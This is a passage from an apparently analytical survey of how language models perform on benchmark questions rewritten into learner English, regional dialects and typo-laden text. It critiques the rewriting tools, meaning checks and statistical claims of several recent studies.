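| Mandarin | 2.0 | 75.3% | 73.5% |
| German | 2.2 | 79.9% | 78.2% |
| Arabic | 3.1 | 70.2% | 69.2% |
| Japanese | 3.2 | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Turkish | 3.3 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Portuguese | 3.3 | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Spanish | 3.5 | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Russian | 3.5 | 74.7% | 72.6% |

The models are five points apart on the original problems but never more than about two points apart on the rewritten ones. The other models also end up close together, and all seven averaged between 72% and 77% at level A, after scoring between 91% and 96% on the original problems. If the rewritten problems were only harder to read, the stronger models should keep more of their lead. If some of the problems no longer had a recoverable answer, we would expect the models to share a ceiling. Under the same assumptions as for WinoGrande, between 17% and 23%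 of the problems would have no recoverable answer, depending on the model.

A model with a lower original score can also look more robust because it has fewer points to lose. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-70B and o4-mini handle non-standard English better. On GSM8K, DeepSeek lost less than the others at level A (16 points, compared with 18 or more), but it also had the lowest original score. The other reasoning model, o4-mini, lost 20 points, about as much as Llama.

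Scores for the different first languages fall fairly consistently as the number of features per question rises. For Gemini, the correlation across the ten versions is about −0.84. Lee and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the amount of training text in each language and partly to its difficulty for English speakers. The Spanish and Portuguese results don't fit the second explanation. Both languages are in the easiest category for English speakers and Japanese is in the hardest, but models scored about ten points higher on the Japanese version. A low score for Arabic speakers' English may therefore mean only that the program changed those questions more.

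One of the paper's examples shows how rewriting can make a problem's arithmetic unclear. The original begins "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert". Trans-EnV made the plural nouns singular and then removed words the model treated as prepositions, which left "Joe has twice many car Robert". A reader might still guess the relationship, but the words that show who has more cars are gone. Later in the problem, "twice as many cars as the number" became "twice many car the number".

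In the 23 words of the problem that the paper prints, the program deleted "as" four times and changed four other words. This 35% edit rate is about three times the rate in FCE exam answers, where preposition errors of all kinds affect only about 1.3 words in 100. This single example may not be typical, but it shows what can happen when a program applies an error everywhere it fits.

#### What the meaning checks show

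Trans-EnV has two safeguards against rewriting that damages the questions. The first is human evaluation. Lee and colleagues recruited three graduate students who had studied English grammar or linguistics and scored highest on a grammar test. The students judged whether each of 150 outputs, 25 from each of six rewriting models, followed its guideline and "completely conserved" the meaning. By majority vote, 132 outputs (88%) passed on both counts. Most of the failures came from a small Llama model that Lee and colleagues did not use for the benchmarks. Gemma 2 27B, which they did use, passed on 23 of 25.

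This is good evidence that a single change usually works, although with only 25 outputs the true rate for Gemma could be from about 75% to 98%. But the students saw only one feature at a time, whereas the finished questions combine vocabulary replacement with an average of between two and three features. If each step independently preserves the meaning with probability $p$, the share of questions that keep their meaning after $k$ steps is $p^k$.

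The second safeguard is the model that checks each change. Lee and colleagues had people label 200 changes the model had accepted and 200 it had rejected, and report a precision of 83.6% and a recall of 97.0%. Precision here is presumably the share of accepted changes that preserved the meaning, and recall the share of meaning-preserving changes that the model accepted. The table shows what different success rates would imply.

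| Assumed success rate per step | Intact after two steps | Intact after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 83.6% (the checker's reported precision) | 70% | 58% |
| 92% (the students' verdict on Gemma) | 85% | 78% |
| 97.0% (if precision and recall were swapped) | 94% | 91% |

The last row is there because the reported precision of 83.6% doesn't fit the design. Any share of 200 accepted changes must be a multiple of 0.5%. The figures would fit if precision and recall had been swapped. Then 194 of the 200 accepted changes (97.0%) would have preserved the meaning, along with 38 of the rejected ones, and 194 is 83.6% of those 232 meaning-preserving changes. We therefore can't tell from the published numbers whether the checker let through many damaged questions or only a few.

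The steps are not really independent either. The checking prompt compares each new version with the original question, so the model has several chances to detect damage. But it can reject only the latest change, so any damage from an earlier step remains. A change in meaning also doesn't always change the answer. For example, a math problem has the same solution if it is about a different kind of fruit.

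The checker can also miss errors that these calculations don't account for. Its instructions require every number and keyword to be preserved, but tell it to ignore grammar and missing or incorrect prepositions. This makes sense for a program that creates such errors on purpose, but in a math problem a preposition can determine the calculation, as in "reduced to 20" and "reduced by 20". A checker that follows these instructions could approve a problem that is missing a preposition needed to solve it.

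The scores are stronger evidence than the checks that rewriting damaged some questions, especially on WinoGrande, but they don't show which ones. Since the rewritten benchmarks are public, a tester can start with the questions that every strong model answers correctly in the original and incorrectly after rewriting. Removing them all automatically would be a mistake, because some may be answerable questions that current models misread. Only people who try the rewritten questions can tell which are still answerable.

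### Adding typing errors

In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu and colleagues combined learner English from Trans-EnV with typing errors from MulTypo, the keyboard-based program by Zhao and colleagues.

#### MulTypo

MulTypo sets the number of typos by multiplying a text's word count by a typo rate. It then picks words at random, weighting each by the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is three times as likely to get a typo as a one-letter word. After each typo, it halves that word's weight, which spreads the errors over the text. The standard rates are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, or 10, 40 and 70 typos per 100 words. FCE exam answers contain about one spelling error per 100 words, so even the lowest rate is high for a careful writer.

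Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages, in a study presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. Typos lowered scores most on math problems, where the Qwen models' average accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest typo rate. They had much less effect on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models tended to lose less. At a typo rate of 0.1, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the Qwen models showed no such trend. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but didn't make them more robust to typos, and giving them more worked examples in the prompt didn't reduce the loss.

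English was among the least affected languages. At the lowest typo rate, changes in English scores ranged from a 2% gain to a 5.6% loss, depending on the model family. Bengali scores fell by between 6% and 18%. These results suggest that typos are a smaller problem in English than an average over many languages would imply.

MulTypo may also be too mild. A Gemma model solved 38.8% of the math problems when Zhao and colleagues inserted MulTypo's typos at a rate of 0.7, but only 16.4% when they inserted real misspellings from Wikipedia at the same rate. Some entries in the Wikipedia collection replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which makes the collection harsher than typing errors alone. MulTypo leaves numbers intact, which probably helps in math. It imitates only physical keyboards, so it doesn't reproduce phone typos or autocorrect errors.

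#### Four versions of each question

Liu and colleagues gave four models four versions of each question: the original, the original with typos, a level A rewrite, and the rewrite with typos. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy on MMLU with Arabic as the first language, one of eight, and a typo rate of 0.7.

| | No typos | Severe typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85.7% | 80.8% |
| Rewritten (Arabic speaker, level A) | 68.8% | 64.1% |

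Severe typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 4.9 points, and the rewriting lowered it by 16.9, even though the typos affected a large share of the words and Trans-EnV usually applied only two or three features in addition to replacing vocabulary. A reader can often still recognize a mistyped word but can't restore one that the rewriting removed or replaced with a word that means something else.

To find out whether the two kinds of error make each other worse, the researchers calculated an interaction term:

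$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{ESL}} + \Delta_{\text{typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the loss of accuracy compared with the original question, and "ESL" (English as a second language) refers to the rewriting. A positive $\delta$ means that the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. In the example, $\delta$ is $16.9 + 4.9 - 21.6$, or 0.2 points, so the combined loss is almost exactly the sum of the two. A small positive value would be expected even if the two kinds of error had independent effects, because a question that each would make the model miss on its own counts only once in the combined loss.

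The paper reports positive interactions on MMLU for all four models, but the evidence is weak for the two with the largest values. The reported average for GPT-5.2 is 10.8 points, which is impossible given the paper's own results. Adding typos always lowered GPT-5.2's score on the rewritten questions, so $\delta$ can't be larger than the loss from typos alone, which was at most 4.9 points. Averaged over all languages and typo rates in the published table, $\delta$ is close to zero.

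The other large value, 11.2 points for Llama 3 8B, depends on an original score of 69.2%, the same as Qwen2.5 7B's. Llama's score drops by 10.5 points at the lowest typo rate, where the other models lose at most two, so the original score may be a copying error. If it is too high, $\delta$ is too high by the same number of points. For the remaining two models, the average interaction is 1.3 points or less.

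#### Inherited damage

Two of the four versions come from Trans-EnV, so any question that it broke is broken in both. Both the loss that Liu and colleagues attribute to learner English and the combined loss include this damage. MulTypo protects numbers, but it can't prevent the damage because it runs after the rewriting. Comparing rewritten questions with and without typos is more reliable, since both sets contain the same broken questions. This comparison will still tend to understate the harm from typos, because typos can't lower a model's score on questions it was already getting wrong.

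The GSM8K results in this study also fit the idea of a shared ceiling. Severe typos lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points for the strongest models and by 18 to 19 for the weaker ones, but rewriting lowered it by 19 to 22 points for all four models, from GPT-5.2 to those with seven or eight billion parameters. One would expect similar drops across models if about a fifth of the rewritten problems had no recoverable answer.

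On IFEval, however, rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score by 14.1 points but DeepSeek-V3.2's by only 0.6. If rewriting had removed conditions from many of the instructions, DeepSeek should have lost more. Rewriting may therefore have broken fewer questions in IFEval than Llama's losses in the earlier study suggest, and an estimate of the share of broken questions in one benchmark shouldn't be applied to another.

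## Rewriting test questions into dialects

Because dialect features follow rules, a program can produce them without predicting anyone's mistakes. Researchers have made dialect versions of benchmarks by applying hand-written grammar rules, by having language models follow lists of features, and by hiring speakers to rewrite the questions. The automatic methods usually lower the scores of capable models by one to three percentage points. Rewriting by speakers sometimes lowers scores much more, although some of that drop may come from rewording the instructions along with the question.

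### Grammar rules

In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for 11 features of AAVE and applied them to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Software first labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical links to other words. Each rule then finds its target construction and rewrites it. A separate step swaps words using 1,988 pairs drawn from tweets, such as "sister" and "sista".

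The rule for leaving out "is" and "are", which linguists call zero copula, treats "She is always studying" roughly as follows:

1. It finds a present-tense "is" or "are".
2. It checks that Standard English would allow a contraction there ("She's always studying") and that the verb isn't negated.
3. It deletes the verb, which gives "She always studying".

AAVE also has a habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly. VALUE doesn't cover it, but its successor Multi-VALUE does, and applying both rules gives "She always be studying". This keeps the original meaning because "always" already shows that the action is habitual. "She is studying right now" can become "She studying right now", but "She be studying" would mean that she studies regularly. A program that inserts "be" without checking the context can therefore change the meaning.

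*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) imitates 50 dialects using rules for 189 of the 235 features in eWAVE, an atlas of English varieties. The program applies a feature everywhere it fits if the atlas rates it A for that dialect, in 60% of those places if it is rated B, and in 30% if it is rated C. These percentages come from the weights the atlas uses for averaging. Since a C means that a feature is extremely rare, the program probably uses C features much more often than speakers do.

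Speakers accepted most of the individual changes. For VALUE, three AAVE speakers judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences, and the majority accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes, depending on the rule. For Multi-VALUE, 72 speakers of ten dialects checked 92 rules, and 74 of the rules were right more than 95% of the time. Only one of the 72 spoke urban African American English. However, errors accumulate when a program applies many rules to one question. Chicano English speakers accepted 82.7% of the rewritten questions, but Indian English speakers accepted only 66.1%, because their dialect's rules change much more of the text. The speakers judged whether each change was grammatical, which doesn't show how often anyone would make it.

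### Six dialects on three benchmarks

In October 2025, *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions from three benchmarks in six dialects. The benchmarks were MMLU, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google) and SciQ (science exam questions). The program left the answer options and any supporting passages in Standard English. The researchers tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini.

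Overall, the losses were small. African American English lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points and Singaporean English by at most 5.6. On BoolQ and MMLU, the losses were several times larger when the researchers counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly in Standard English. They give these losses as 5 to 16 points on BoolQ and 7 to 20 on MMLU for the two dialects, though the highest values in their table are 16.7 and 21.6. The ranges below cover the three models.

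| Benchmark | Dialect | Loss on all rewritten questions (points) | Loss among questions first answered correctly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | African American | 1.9 to 3.6 | 5.0 to 14.1 |
| BoolQ | Singaporean | 3.1 to 5.6 | 7.7 to 16.7 |
| SciQ | African American | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| SciQ | Singaporean | 1.6 to 2.6 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| MMLU | African American | −0.1 (a gain) to 2.3 | 7.7 to 15.6 |
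| MMLU | Singaporean | 0.0 to 2.8 | 10.1 to 21.6 |

The researchers prefer the last column because it covers questions a model answers correctly in Standard English but misses in the dialect. They argue that questions the model misses in both versions are less informative about the disparity.

#### Why the selected losses are larger

Testing only the questions a model first answered correctly in Standard English inflates the loss in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly in any wording. On the other 40, its answer depends on the exact wording and is right half the time. The model gets 80 right in Standard English and, on average, 80 right in the dialect, so the dialect does no harm overall. But 20 of the original 80 correct answers were lucky, and about 10 of those will be wrong after the rewording. The measured loss is therefore about 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.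 The model will also get about 10 questions right that it first got wrong, but the selection excludes them.

In general, if $a$ is the accuracy on the original questions, $b$ the share of correct answers that become wrong, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that become right, then

$$\text{overall loss} = ab - (1-a)c$$

The last column of the table contains only $b$. Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on MMLU in both Standard and Singaporean English, yet 21.6% of its correct answers became wrong in Singaporean English. Those answers make up about 7.4% of all the questions, so about as many wrong answers must have become correct. Guessing among four options would score 25%, which suggests that many of Gemma's correct answers were lucky guesses. In Singaporean English, GPT-4o-mini went from right to wrong on about 8% of the MMLU questions and from wrong to right on about 5%, a net loss of 2.8 points.

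A tester can measure how much of $b$ comes from rewording alone by adding a second Standard English version of each question. If 9% of correct answers become wrong after an ordinary paraphrase and 11% after the dialect version, only the extra two percentage points are evidence of a problem with the dialect.

The same problem affects the study's analysis of individual grammar rules. It found that three rules each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where they applied: zero copula, "it" for "there" ("It's some milk in the fridge"), and "y'all" for "you". Using "y'all" hardly makes an exam question harder to understand, so some of that loss may come from the flips that any rewording would cause.

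The overall losses can also be misleading when the rules leave many questions unchanged, because the Standard English score covers the whole benchmark while the dialect score covers only the changed questions. GPT-4o-mini appears to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, more than in any other dialect, although that dialect is the closest to Standard English. It scored 65.4% on the changed questions, which made up 58% of the benchmark, and kept 95.2% of its original correct answers on them. Its original score on those questions was therefore at most 65.4/0.952, or 68.7%, so the dialect lowered its score by at most 3.3 points. The changed questions were probably harder than the rest. The figures for African American and Singaporean English are more reliable because the rules changed at least 95% of the questions in every benchmark.

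### Dialect versions from Trans-EnV

Lee and colleagues also used Trans-EnV to rewrite their six benchmarks in 18 dialects. They took the dialect features from eWAVE and did not simplify the vocabulary. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points on knowledge tasks and 4.7 on reasoning tasks, far less than the 10.9 and 22.6 points for learner English.

Most of the loss on reasoning tasks comes from WinoGrande. The published scores imply an average loss of 10.9 points on that benchmark, compared with 2.0 on GSM8K and 0.5 on HellaSwag. Without WinoGrande, the average loss on reasoning tasks is 1.3 points, the same as on knowledge tasks. The reasoning figure would be 2.0 without o4-mini's odd result on HellaSwag, where its score rose by 6.6 points in dialect. WinoGrande's questions are short and depend on working out which of two things a sentence refers to, so changing a few words could easily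 damage them. All the models still averaged above 60%, so the damage is probably less severe than in the learner versions, where they scored below chance.

Trans-EnV and Multi-VALUE can be compared on MMLU, where both studies tested GPT-4o-mini in three of the same dialects. Its score fell by 1.2 points in African American English with Trans-EnV and by 2.3 with Multi-VALUE. The losses were 2.2 and 2.8 points in Appalachian English, and 2.2 and 1.7 in the English of the southeastern United States. The studies used different prompts and question selections, so gaps of about a point or less may not come from the rewriting method.

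### Whether the features are too dense

A common criticism of automatic rewriting is that it uses too many dialect features and puts some in the wrong places. Ziems and colleagues found misplaced features in VALUE. One rule turned "has not been solved" into "done not been solved", and the rule that drops possessive endings produced "someone deleted Instagram account", which could mean that someone deleted the account. The word-swapping step changed "the right church" to "the rite church", which suggests a ceremony. Ziems and colleagues also count dropping "is" or "are" in a question as an error, although the contraction test would often allow it. Idioms and brand names need exceptions too. For example, speakers would not drop the possessive from "Reese's Pieces".

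*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader criticism. Linguists or other native speakers rated eWAVE's features again for nine national varieties, and their ratings matched the atlas only 34% of the time. The study's annotators also found that text produced from the atlas sounded exaggerated and sometimes archaic. In a message about a messy linen closet, Trans-EnV's Irish version reads, "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat and accessible?" DialectLLM's version has "What tips ye have" instead, and uses the Irish term "hot press" for the closet.

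Some of the disagreement with eWAVE may have other causes, since the atlas describes speech, often in particular regions, while the new raters judged features for typed conversations and whole countries. Oh and colleagues also found an error that matters more for a benchmark. An example written by a language model for Trans-EnV changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum". The model that followed this example began dropping expressions of time, so "It rained on Monday" became "It has rained", which makes a question unanswerable if it depends on the day.

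DialectLLM adds vocabulary and spelling to the grammatical features, and annotators preferred its output over earlier methods' in 98.8% of comparisons. But it still converts ratings into the same frequencies of 100%, 60% and 30%, so its text may sound natural but contain features in unnatural proportions. It also builds its conversations around words that differ between dialects, which makes such words more common than in ordinary messages. The accompanying benchmark tests whether models can identify a dialect and choose a suitable reply. The best of 17 models averaged only about 70% on these tasks, but a model that fails to recognise Canadian English might still answer a Canadian's question correctly.

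VALUE and Multi-VALUE acknowledge that their synthetic text is denser in dialect features than real writing, and defend this as a stress test in which rare features are made more common to expose a model's weaknesses. In the Multi-VALUE paper, Ziems and colleagues describe a score on the synthetic text as a lower bound on performance in the real dialect, and advise developers to test on natural text as well before releasing a product.

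This defence is reasonable if the aim is to find constructions that confuse a model, because an extremely rare feature would appear too seldom in a natural sample for anyone to measure its effect. But the resulting average describes an invented mixture of features, so it can't estimate how much accuracy a model loses on a typical speaker's text. The claim of a lower bound also assumes that the rules cover everything in the dialect that could cause errors. If a speaker uses vocabulary or phrasing that no rule covers, a model could do worse on the speaker's text than on the stress test.

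### Rules from speech applied to written text

Rules can also produce too few dialect features if the source text offers few places to use them. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, found this problem with five regional dialects of Korean. He collected dialect words and endings from transcribed conversations and built rules to insert them into standard sentences written by a language model. The sentences were in a written style, and the rules inserted dialect features at only 22% to 62% of the rate found in real dialect text. In one trial, asking the model for conversational sentences raised this figure from 39% to about 80%.

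The same thing can happen in English, because eWAVE's features come from speech and most of them may not fit a formal exam question. The program might then use the few that fit wherever it can and still produce a question with less dialect than a speaker would write. Increasing the firing rate can't solve this, because the sentence itself has to change.

Han's main finding concerns how to check synthetic dialect. He trained copies of one language model on either real or synthetic dialect text, then asked them to write in each dialect. He measured how much of the benefit of real data the synthetic data recovered:

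$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{synthetic} - \text{base}}{\text{real} - \text{base}}$$

Each term is a model's score, and "base" is the model before any dialect training. The best synthetic version recovered 92.3% of the benefit when Han counted known dialect markers in the output. Recovery was 119.3% on a second marker-based score, which measured whether the markers belonged to the right region. That would make synthetic data better than real data, but recovery was only 72.4% when he compared the output with sentences from real speakers.

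The marker scores were too high because every marker on the scoring list was one the rules could insert. To confirm this, Han removed a fifth of the markers from the rules, generated new training text, and scored the models only on the removed markers. Recovery fell from 91.8% to 8.1%. The models' ability to understand dialect, identify regions and produce sentences similar to those of real speakers did not decline.

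The study covered one base model and had no human ratings of the output, and Korean dialect markers may behave differently from English grammar. But the flaw in the scoring doesn't depend on the language. Rewriting questions with eWAVE rules and then counting eWAVE features in the result mostly confirms that the rules were applied. A better check would use features taken from an independent sample of speakers' writing.

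### Questions rewritten by speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAVE speakers to create ReDial, the largest speaker-written set among these studies, for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. It contains 1,216 pairs of questions in Standard English and AAVE, taken from seven benchmarks: 314 programming tasks, 362 logic questions, 300 math problems and 240 planning problems.

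The AAVE speakers could add filler words to make each question sound natural, but they had to preserve its numbers, names and other essential information. Only people with a background in computer science rewrote the programming tasks. A second AAVE speaker then checked that each version sounded natural, and people who didn't speak AAVE checked that no information was missing. GPT-4o also flagged possible errors for people to review. Any question that failed a check went back to the speakers.

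The rewriting changes more than grammar. A programming task that begins "Check if in given list of numbers" becomes "Say you got a list of numbers yeah?" This turns a written instruction into conversation, which makes room for dialect features that wouldn't fit in the original. Some choices also depart from textbook descriptions of AAVE. One math problem includes "How much money John be missin'", although the missing money seems to be a single situation, which wouldn't normally take habitual "be". People can exaggerate their dialect when paid to write in it, so a speaker's rewrite may differ from the prompt they would ordinarily write.

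Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Three of the strongest models at the time lost between 2.6 and 11.6 points:

| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |

Most of GPT-4o's loss comes from the planning problems, which list the steps of a project and ask for the shortest time to finish it. Its accuracy on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. These problems make up about a fifth of the set, so they account for 9.3 of the 11.6 points. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o scored 76.2% in Standard English and 66.2% in AAVE. This prompt removed most of the loss without adding any information about the dialect, so GPT-4o may have understood the AAVE versions but been less likely to work through the steps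 before answering.

The drop in accuracy could come from the instructions, because the speakers rewrote those as well as the questions. For example, the standard instruction to "encode the final answer" between two tags became "wrap that answer up" in the AAVE versions. On GSM8K, however, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 68% in Standard English to 92% in AAVE. The new instructions probably changed how the model worked or how it presented its answers, since it seems unlikely that it understands AAVE so much better. A tester can separate the effect of the dialect from that of the instructions by having speakers rewrite only the question and keeping the instructions in Standard English.

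#### What the grammar rules leave out

Lin and colleagues also applied Multi-VALUE's AAVE rules to their standard questions and tested five of the models. Scores generally fell as the density of AAVE features increased, but for four of the five models, even the maximum density lowered scores much less than the speakers' versions did. This contradicts the idea that a stress test gives a lower bound on performance.

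Unfamiliar text alone doesn't seem to explain the harm either. The researchers added typos to the standard questions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAVE versions, and the two larger models tested still did worse on AAVE. They conclude that AAVE phrasing and conversational habits cause problems that grammar rules don't capture. The words that best distinguished the two versions included "up", "gon" and "gotta", and GPT-4o's performance tended to drop more on questions with more of these words. But "up" often appears in the reworded instruction about wrapping up the answer, so this correlation may also partly reflect the instructions.

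Speakers can also introduce errors when they rewrite a question. In one problem about selling pies, GPT-4o assumed that Sunday's sales of apple pie were 15 more than Saturday's, which the researchers count as a reasoning error. But in the printed AAVE version, Saturday's sales were 4 fewer than Sunday's, and the seller then sold "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. Read naturally, the two statements contradict each other, so the model may have restated the problem correctly. None of the checks caught the contradiction, though one example doesn't show how common such errors are.

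### Comparing human and automatic rewriting

Only a few published results compare speakers' versions with automatic ones on similar tasks. The table shows losses in points. In each of the first four rows, both figures are for the same model. In the last row, the automatic figure is the average for seven models on Trans-EnV's AAVE version, and the speakers' figure is the average for o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ReDial.

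| Task and dialect | Model | Automatic | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, Indian English | BERT | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Questions about a passage, Indian English | RoBERTa | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, AAVE | RoBERTa | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, AAVE | RoBERTa | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| School math (GSM8K), AAVE | Several large models | 0.7 | 1.3 |

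In the studies in the first four rows, speakers started from the program's output, so the two columns had to be similar. This makes the rows weaker evidence than they seem that rules predict results on real dialect. For Indian English, speakers saw only questions that Multi-VALUE had changed, and either accepted the changes, removed the bad ones or rephrased the question. As expected, removing bad changes reduced the loss. In VALUE, speakers approved the program's version unchanged for 68% of the film reviews in the test set and 79% of the sentence pairs in the fourth row.

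The math comparison is more independent because ReDial's speakers started from the standard questions. But ReDial includes only 150 GSM8K problems, and the average drop of 1.3 points on the speakers' versions is a net loss of six correct answers out of 450. GPT-4o got two more right in AAVE than in Standard English. These strong models lost little on school math with either method, and the data can't show which method lowered scores more. Older models lost far more on the speakers' versions, including 30 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap between rule-based and speaker-written versions also looks larger on ReDial as a whole, partly because of the planning problems and reworded instructions.

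These results support different uses for the three methods. Rules are best for testing a single feature, because the tester can change only that feature and compare matched pairs. Language models can also rewrite vocabulary and spelling, which makes broad coverage practical, but people need to check that the new questions have the same answers. Speakers can provide phrasing that no rule or feature list includes, but their versions are still rewrites of someone else's questions, and few varieties have them. *DiaLLM* (2026) found only one suitable benchmark for British, Indian and Australian English, BESSTIE, which covers sentiment and sarcasm. For AAVE, *DiaLLM* relied on VALUE's rules.

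A tester who can afford to pay dialect speakers could ask them to write two versions of each question, one in their dialect and one in casual Standard English. Neither version would have the benchmark's formal wording, so the difference in a model's scores between them would be closer to the effect of the dialect. The casual version would also provide the paraphrase baseline missing from the October 2025 study.

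## Testing with prompts from real users

Dialect speakers who rewrote benchmark questions worked from someone else's text. People who use a chatbot write their own requests, so they also decide what to mention, how to arrange it and what instructions to give. Only prompts that people compose themselves can show the effect of those decisions, and few studies have tested models on such prompts. In the main study of non-native English, most of the prompt writers were close to fluent. A newer study starts from real chatbot requests, but a language model wrote the English.

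### Prompts from native and non-native speakers

For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2025) paid 124 people to write more than 12,000 prompts for ten tasks. For each of 100 examples per task, participants saw the instructions, the answer the model should give, and a prompt with a gap. They filled the gap to get the model to give that answer.

In one task, the model reads an impractical statement such as "We eat many people" and picks the best of three reasons why it doesn't make sense. The participant writes all three reasons, knowing that the answer has to be C. Two people working on the same example therefore have the same target answer but may write quite different prompts.

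The participants were 38 native and 86 non-native speakers. Reusens and colleagues classed native speakers as "Western native" if they had learned English from native speakers from countries such as the United States or the United Kingdom, and grouped the other native speakers separately. Five of the tasks have an objectively correct answer. In a sixth, which the researchers call subjective, the model predicts a product review's star rating. The table shows average accuracy for five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen1.5 7B.

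| Writers | Objective tasks | Guessing a review's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Western native | 86.6% | 73.7% |
| Non-Western native | 84.9% | 79.9% |
| Non-native | 85.2% | 80.4% |

On the objective tasks, accuracy was 1.4 points lower for non-native writers than for Western native ones, or about 11% more wrong answers. Non-Western native speakers did no better than non-native ones, so being a native speaker doesn't explain the gap by itself. Chance may explain some of the gap, since only two to five Western native speakers wrote prompts for each of the ten sets of examples.

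The size of the gap also depends on the analysis. In the October 2024 preprint of the study, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) compared all native with all non-native speakers, and no model's accuracy differed by more than about one point. GPT-4o scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for non-native ones. The gap is larger in the published version partly because it groups speakers differently. The researchers probably also changed how they averaged the scores, because even with the new grouping, the five models' preprint scores average about 86.4% for Western native speakers and 86.0% for everyone else.

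#### Whether the English caused the errors

The paper's example suggests that some of the gap has little to do with grammar or spelling. For "We eat many people", a non-native speaker wrote "People can't be eaten" as reason B and "Eating people is a crime" as reason C. GPT-4o chose B, which counted as wrong. Reusens and colleagues explain that B is a direct translation from the writer's first language and means the same as a wrong option in a native speaker's version, that eating people is physically impossible. But both sentences are correct English, and many human readers would also choose B. GPT-4o answered the native speaker's version correctly, even though it contains a misspelling ("phyiscally").

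When the researchers read other wrong answers, they found that non-native speakers' prompts were often ambiguous, or that their phrasing made a wrong option seem plausible. They regard this as bias in the models. It may instead be harder to write a good multiple-choice question in a second language. The non-native speakers spent an average of 3.3 minutes on each example, compared with 2.1 minutes for the native speakers. A program that adds errors to a finished question can't reproduce this difficulty, because the options have already been written.

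In the review task, participants wrote reviews to match an assigned rating of one to five stars. The models guessed the rating less accurately for Western native speakers than for the other groups, often because they guessed too high. About 70% of GPT-4o's wrong guesses for Western native speakers were too high, compared with about half for the other groups. In the paper's example, a native speaker assigned four stars wrote only that some mixed vegetables did not disappoint, and GPT-4o guessed five. The model seems to have understood the English, but the review contained no hint of why it was not a five-star review. Reusens and colleagues suggest that cultural differences are the cause.

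In the other four tasks, the model wrote something, such as a paraphrase or a news article based on a summary. A language model scored the results for fluency, coherence and relevance, and the scores showed no clear differences between the groups. The preprint had reported that models did better for non-native speakers on these tasks, but it mainly measured how closely each response matched the model's response to the original benchmark prompt. Non-native speakers tended to stay close to the source text when they paraphrased or summarised, which may have raised their scores. When writers can choose their own content, a tester shouldn't use overlap with a fixed reference as the only measure of quality.

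#### Who and what the study leaves out

Of the 86 non-native speakers, 72 rated their own English as advanced (C1 or C2). Writers at higher levels got better results on the objective and subjective classification tasks, so a study of beginners might find a larger gap. The small difference in this study therefore doesn't contradict the large losses under Trans-EnV, which imitates writing at levels A and B.

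Reusens and colleagues also removed prompts that were unrelated to the task, gave away the answer, broke the required format or showed that the writer had misunderstood. The acceptance rates in their appendix imply that they rejected about one prompt in six from both native and non-native speakers. (The text mentions 162 removed prompts, but those probably belong only to the 12 examples they dropped entirely.) The equal rates suggest that the cleaning did not favour either group, but it could still hide a difference between them, since someone who misunderstands a task because of the language will send a bad prompt to a real chatbot and get a bad answer.

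All five models date from May 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o already made few errors on the objective tasks, so newer models might show a smaller gap simply because there is less room for one. The gap might reappear on harder tasks.

### Telling the model about the writer

Reusens and colleagues also tested whether describing the writer to the model affects its performance. In the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, they told the model to respond "as if you are interacting with" a native or non-native speaker. Average accuracy on objective tasks was lower when the prompt described the writer as non-native, whether or not that was true. The description made little difference on the review task or the writing tasks.

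Most of the drop came from Claude 3 Sonnet, which scored 87% to 88% when the line read "native" and 63% when it read "non-native", according to the preprint by Reusens and colleagues. The other four models lost at most two points, and GPT-4o's scores did not change. Sonnet answered 668 prompts in Spanish and a few dozen in other languages, although these languages had no connection to the writers' first languages. Claude 3 Haiku often explained several answer options instead of choosing one, which the scoring counted as wrong.

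The researchers call this anchoring, after the human tendency to rely too much on the first information received. A simpler explanation is that the added line is also an instruction about how to respond. The model could be following it clumsily when it adds extra explanation or replies in another language. A tester could check this by stating only that the user is a non-native speaker.

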